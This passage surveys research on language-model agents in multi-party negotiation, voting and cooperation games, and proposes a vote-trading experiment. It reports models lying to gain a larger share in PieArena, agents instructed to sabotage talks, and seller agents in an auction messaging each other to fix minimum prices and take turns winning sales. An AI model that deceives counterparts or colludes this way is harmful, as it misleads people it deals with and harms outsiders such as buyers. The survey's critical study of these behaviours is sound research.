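*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classroom exercise in which a developer, a funder and four other parties negotiate over a building project. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which allows 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. A deal passes if at least five parties, including the developer and the funder, reach their minimums. Only about 55 of the possible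 deals meet this condition. After 24 turns of discussion, the developer proposes the final deal.

GPT-4 passed a deal in 81% of games when prompted to infer the others' preferences, select a deal and plan its next move, but in only 15% when also prompted to calculate its scores for earlier deals and list several candidates. GPT-3.5 never did better than 20%.

Even with GPT-4's best prompt, all six parties got at least their minimum in only 33% of games. In another 48%, the deal passed with one party below its minimum. In the basic version of the game, each party gets its minimum if the talks fail, so that party would have been better off with no deal. This resembles the external cost of a majority's bargain, except that the losing party was present while the others agreed.

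García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated the experiment with other models. Some of their results were:

| Model | At least five parties satisfied | All six satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 60% | 30% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 40% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | 30% | 0% |

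Every deal that GPT-4o Mini passed left one party below its minimum. But each model played only ten games, so the difference between the first and third rows is two games.

García and colleagues also tested whether the talks were necessary. They had a single model play the developer, read the description of the game and propose a final deal without hearing from anyone. In many versions of the game, this worked about as well as a negotiation among six agents. The developer can guess from an environmental league's name what it probably wants. The program counts a party as agreeing whenever the deal reaches its minimum, so the other parties can affect the result only by persuading the developer. A high agreement rate may therefore reflect one model's good guesses rather than bargaining among six.

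The talks do matter when an agent tries to exploit them. Abdelnabi and colleagues told one agent either to maximise its own score (the greedy version) or to sabotage the negotiation (the adversarial version). The other agents could concede more to the greedy agent, and a saboteur could build a coalition against a chosen victim. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agents negotiated in the same group, GPT-4 got more from a given role than GPT-3.5 did.

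### Language models against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on cases from a business-school negotiation course, in which two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds. When different models negotiated with each other, the share of talks that ended in a deal ranged from 78.9% for ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5% for Grok-4.1-fast. GPT-5 reached a deal in 96.1% of its talks.

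In one case, two sides negotiate a job offer with several terms. Both can gain if each concedes on the terms that matter less to it, as in a vote trade, but here there are no outsiders who could be left worse off. The table shows the pair's joint gain over walking away, as a normalised score. In the last column, the models had extra steps for tracking the other side's preferences and planning their tactics.

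| Both sides played by | Joint gain | With planning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.874 | |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Without the planning steps, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 did significantly better than the 23 pairs of students, and several models, including Claude Opus 4.5, did significantly worse. No model did significantly worse than the students when it used the planning steps.

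GPT-5 also negotiated against students. It took 60.3% of the available gain when they haggled over the price of a property. When they negotiated a job offer with seven terms, the students took 53.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students had just received coaching in this type of negotiation, and GPT-5 had its planning steps.

Some models did well partly by lying. Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate was 39.9% and GPT-5.2's was 33.9%, compared with 11.3% for Grok-4. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate rose from 23.3% in cases with several issues to 50.4% in cases about price alone, perhaps because the other side can check fewer of the claims about a price.

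Mistakes matter more for the theory of vote trading, which assumes that traders know whether they gain. GPT-5.2's calculations were always correct, but GPT-4.1's were correct only 5.4% of the time. In 5% of cases, ERNIE-4.5 broke the rule against accepting less than it would get by walking away. A trade between agents that miscalculate may not be an improving trade, and then the proofs about where improving trades lead don't apply.

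### Signs of reciprocal voting

In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), the agents vote instead of making a joint deal. Each game presents a legal problem about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns its author 10 points, and tied proposals earn their authors 5 points each. The agents can see all earlier votes.

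Hota and Jokinen measured how often an agent votes for another agent that voted for it in the previous round. Agents returned 16% of such votes in groups of ten different open-source models and 45% in groups of five copies of one model.

The paper does not compare these figures with chance. An agent that picked a proposal at random would return a particular vote 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five, so the rate in mixed groups is only a little higher than random voting would produce. The rate among copies is more than twice as high, but that doesn't prove that they were exchanging favours. Copies of a model may tend to vote for the same kinds of proposals. They also voted for themselves more often, which would raise the rate if such votes count as returned.

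This is also not vote trading in the sense used for committees. The agents care only about winning, and every win is worth the same, so none of them can give up a vote on a minor issue for help on a major one.

Under this scoring, all the agents can gain if each votes for itself, because every round is then a tie and everyone gets 5 points. In the mixed groups, the most successful model, DeepSeek-R1, won 21 of 120 rounds, and 30 rounds had no winner. Even if it got 5 points in each of those 30, it averaged at most 3 points a round. All ten models would have scored more if they had always voted for themselves. No agent would have had a reason to do otherwise, since voting for another agent's proposal would have made that agent the winner.

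### Mechanisms that sustain cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to keep agents from such mutual losses in *CoopEval*, using the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers added one of these mechanisms at a time:

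- *Repetition*: the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- *Reputation*: players change partners each round but can see how the new partner behaved before.
- *Mediation*: players may let a mediator choose for them, according to a published plan.
- *Contracts*: players may agree on payments to one another that depend on what each does.

A mediator could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. A contract could require a player who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 2 points. The defector would then end up with 1 point instead of 3, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

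The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, and the group chose by *approval voting*, in which everyone may vote for as many proposals as they like and the proposal with the most votes wins.

The results below are scaled so that 0% is the result when everyone defects and 100% is the result when everyone cooperates. The first column shows the average over all match-ups between models. The second shows the results of a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

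| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | |
| Reputation, the partner's own record only | 32% | |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, and only GPT-4o often cooperated. Contracts and mediation worked best. Contracts had a higher average than mediation, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that the group had chosen. Mediation's disadvantage disappeared once those two models became rare.

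In theory, every mechanism in the table can support full cooperation among rational players, although the version of reputation without past partners' records does so only in a weaker sense. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome the agents will reach. Reputation did badly partly because the models didn't reward cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record.

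The benchmark covers only games in which everyone affected is a player. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can be harmful when agents ignore the interests of others, as in collusion. A contract that stops two players from defecting could also stop two sellers from undercutting each other.

### Sellers who fix prices

A forum report, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes an auction in which agents made such agreements without a contract. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds, each instructed to maximise its total profit. Each round, they submitted sealed bids and asking prices, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint between their bid and asking price. The agents could also message each other. The prompt explained how to send messages but did not suggest any use for them.

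Models from every developer, when acting as sellers, used the messages to agree on minimum prices. Suppose a buyer bids 90 and a seller whose cost is 60 asks 62. They trade at the midpoint, 76. If the sellers agree to ask 80 and the buyer's bid doesn't change, the price rises to 85. The seller gains 9 and the buyer, who had no part in the agreement, loses 9. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4 seller told the others that together they had pushed prices from 66 to 83.

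Some sellers agreed to take turns making sales. In one round, a seller would ask slightly more than another and so lose the sale, and in the next round the other would return the favor. These agreements resemble vote trades, but they were only promises, so a seller could break one by asking less.

Another language model, o3, scored the records from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. Scores were at least 7 in 75% of games for Grok 4, 71% for DeepSeek R1, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 23% for GPT-4o.

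The quoted messages leave little doubt that the models tried to fix prices, but the percentages are weaker evidence. They depend on the judgement of one model, o3, which was also among the models tested, with 51% of its games at 7 or above. The score also doesn't measure harm. In a version that blocked messages between sellers, a Claude Opus 4 seller and a buyer repeatedly agreed to trade at 52, which o3 scored 9 out of 10. A buyer and a seller who agree on a price may just be bargaining, although their deal can shut out rivals.

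The report doesn't measure how much the buyers lost, which would require comparing prices in otherwise identical auctions with and without messages. The prompt may also have encouraged the behaviour, since it described each agent as only an execution algorithm, with another system handling the risk checks. The market was simplified too, as its trades cleared at the midpoint of two sealed offers, which real trades seldom do.

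### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested whether trades among AI agents can cycle or leave all of them worse off. The experiments above couldn't settle this because chip trades don't change the payoffs of agents outside the trade, *PieArena* has only two parties at a time, the six-party game ends with a single offer, and the agents in *NomicLaw* have no issues of differing importance to trade across.

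The committee of Rosa, Sam and Tess would be a suitable test for language-model agents. Three agents would each have one ballot on each of the six motions and know what every result was worth to them, and they could trade ballots in pairs before the vote. Each of the three trades would benefit the two agents who made it, but together the trades would take every agent from 8 points to 6.

A second version, in which winning alone is worth 5 points instead of 3, would help to explain the result, because the same trades would then benefit everyone. Agents that make these trades in both versions are probably following their immediate gains, while those that make them only in the second are probably considering what the others will do. If the agents' trades have little to do with their stakes in either version, a low total is a sign of confusion rather than the paradox.

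Researchers could look for cycles using the seven-voter committee in which four voters make a deal and then undo it in pairs. They would let the agents trade for a fixed number of turns and record whether the same distribution of ballots kept recurring. They could run the same test with agents that trade at random to measure how often this happens by chance. Repeated returns to the same distribution would be a real cycle if each trade benefited the agents who made it, but a single return could be the correction of a mistake.

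The researchers would also have to change the names and numbers in the published examples, because the models may have read the originals. They should test mixed groups as well as copies of one model, since GPT-4o's generosity was harmless largely because its partners were just as generous. They should also compare trades in which agents hand over their ballots with trades that rest on promises the agents can break.

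Each trade among Rosa, Sam and Tess leaves the outsider 4 points worse off. Another condition could test a contract that makes each of the two traders give her 2 points. When winning alone is worth 3, a trader would gain 1 point from the trade and give up 2, so nobody would trade and everyone would keep 8. When it is worth 5, a trader would gain 3 and give up 2, so the trades would go ahead and everyone would end with 10. Tewolde and colleagues' agents often wrote workable contracts for simpler games, and the experiment could show whether agents would find this one without help.
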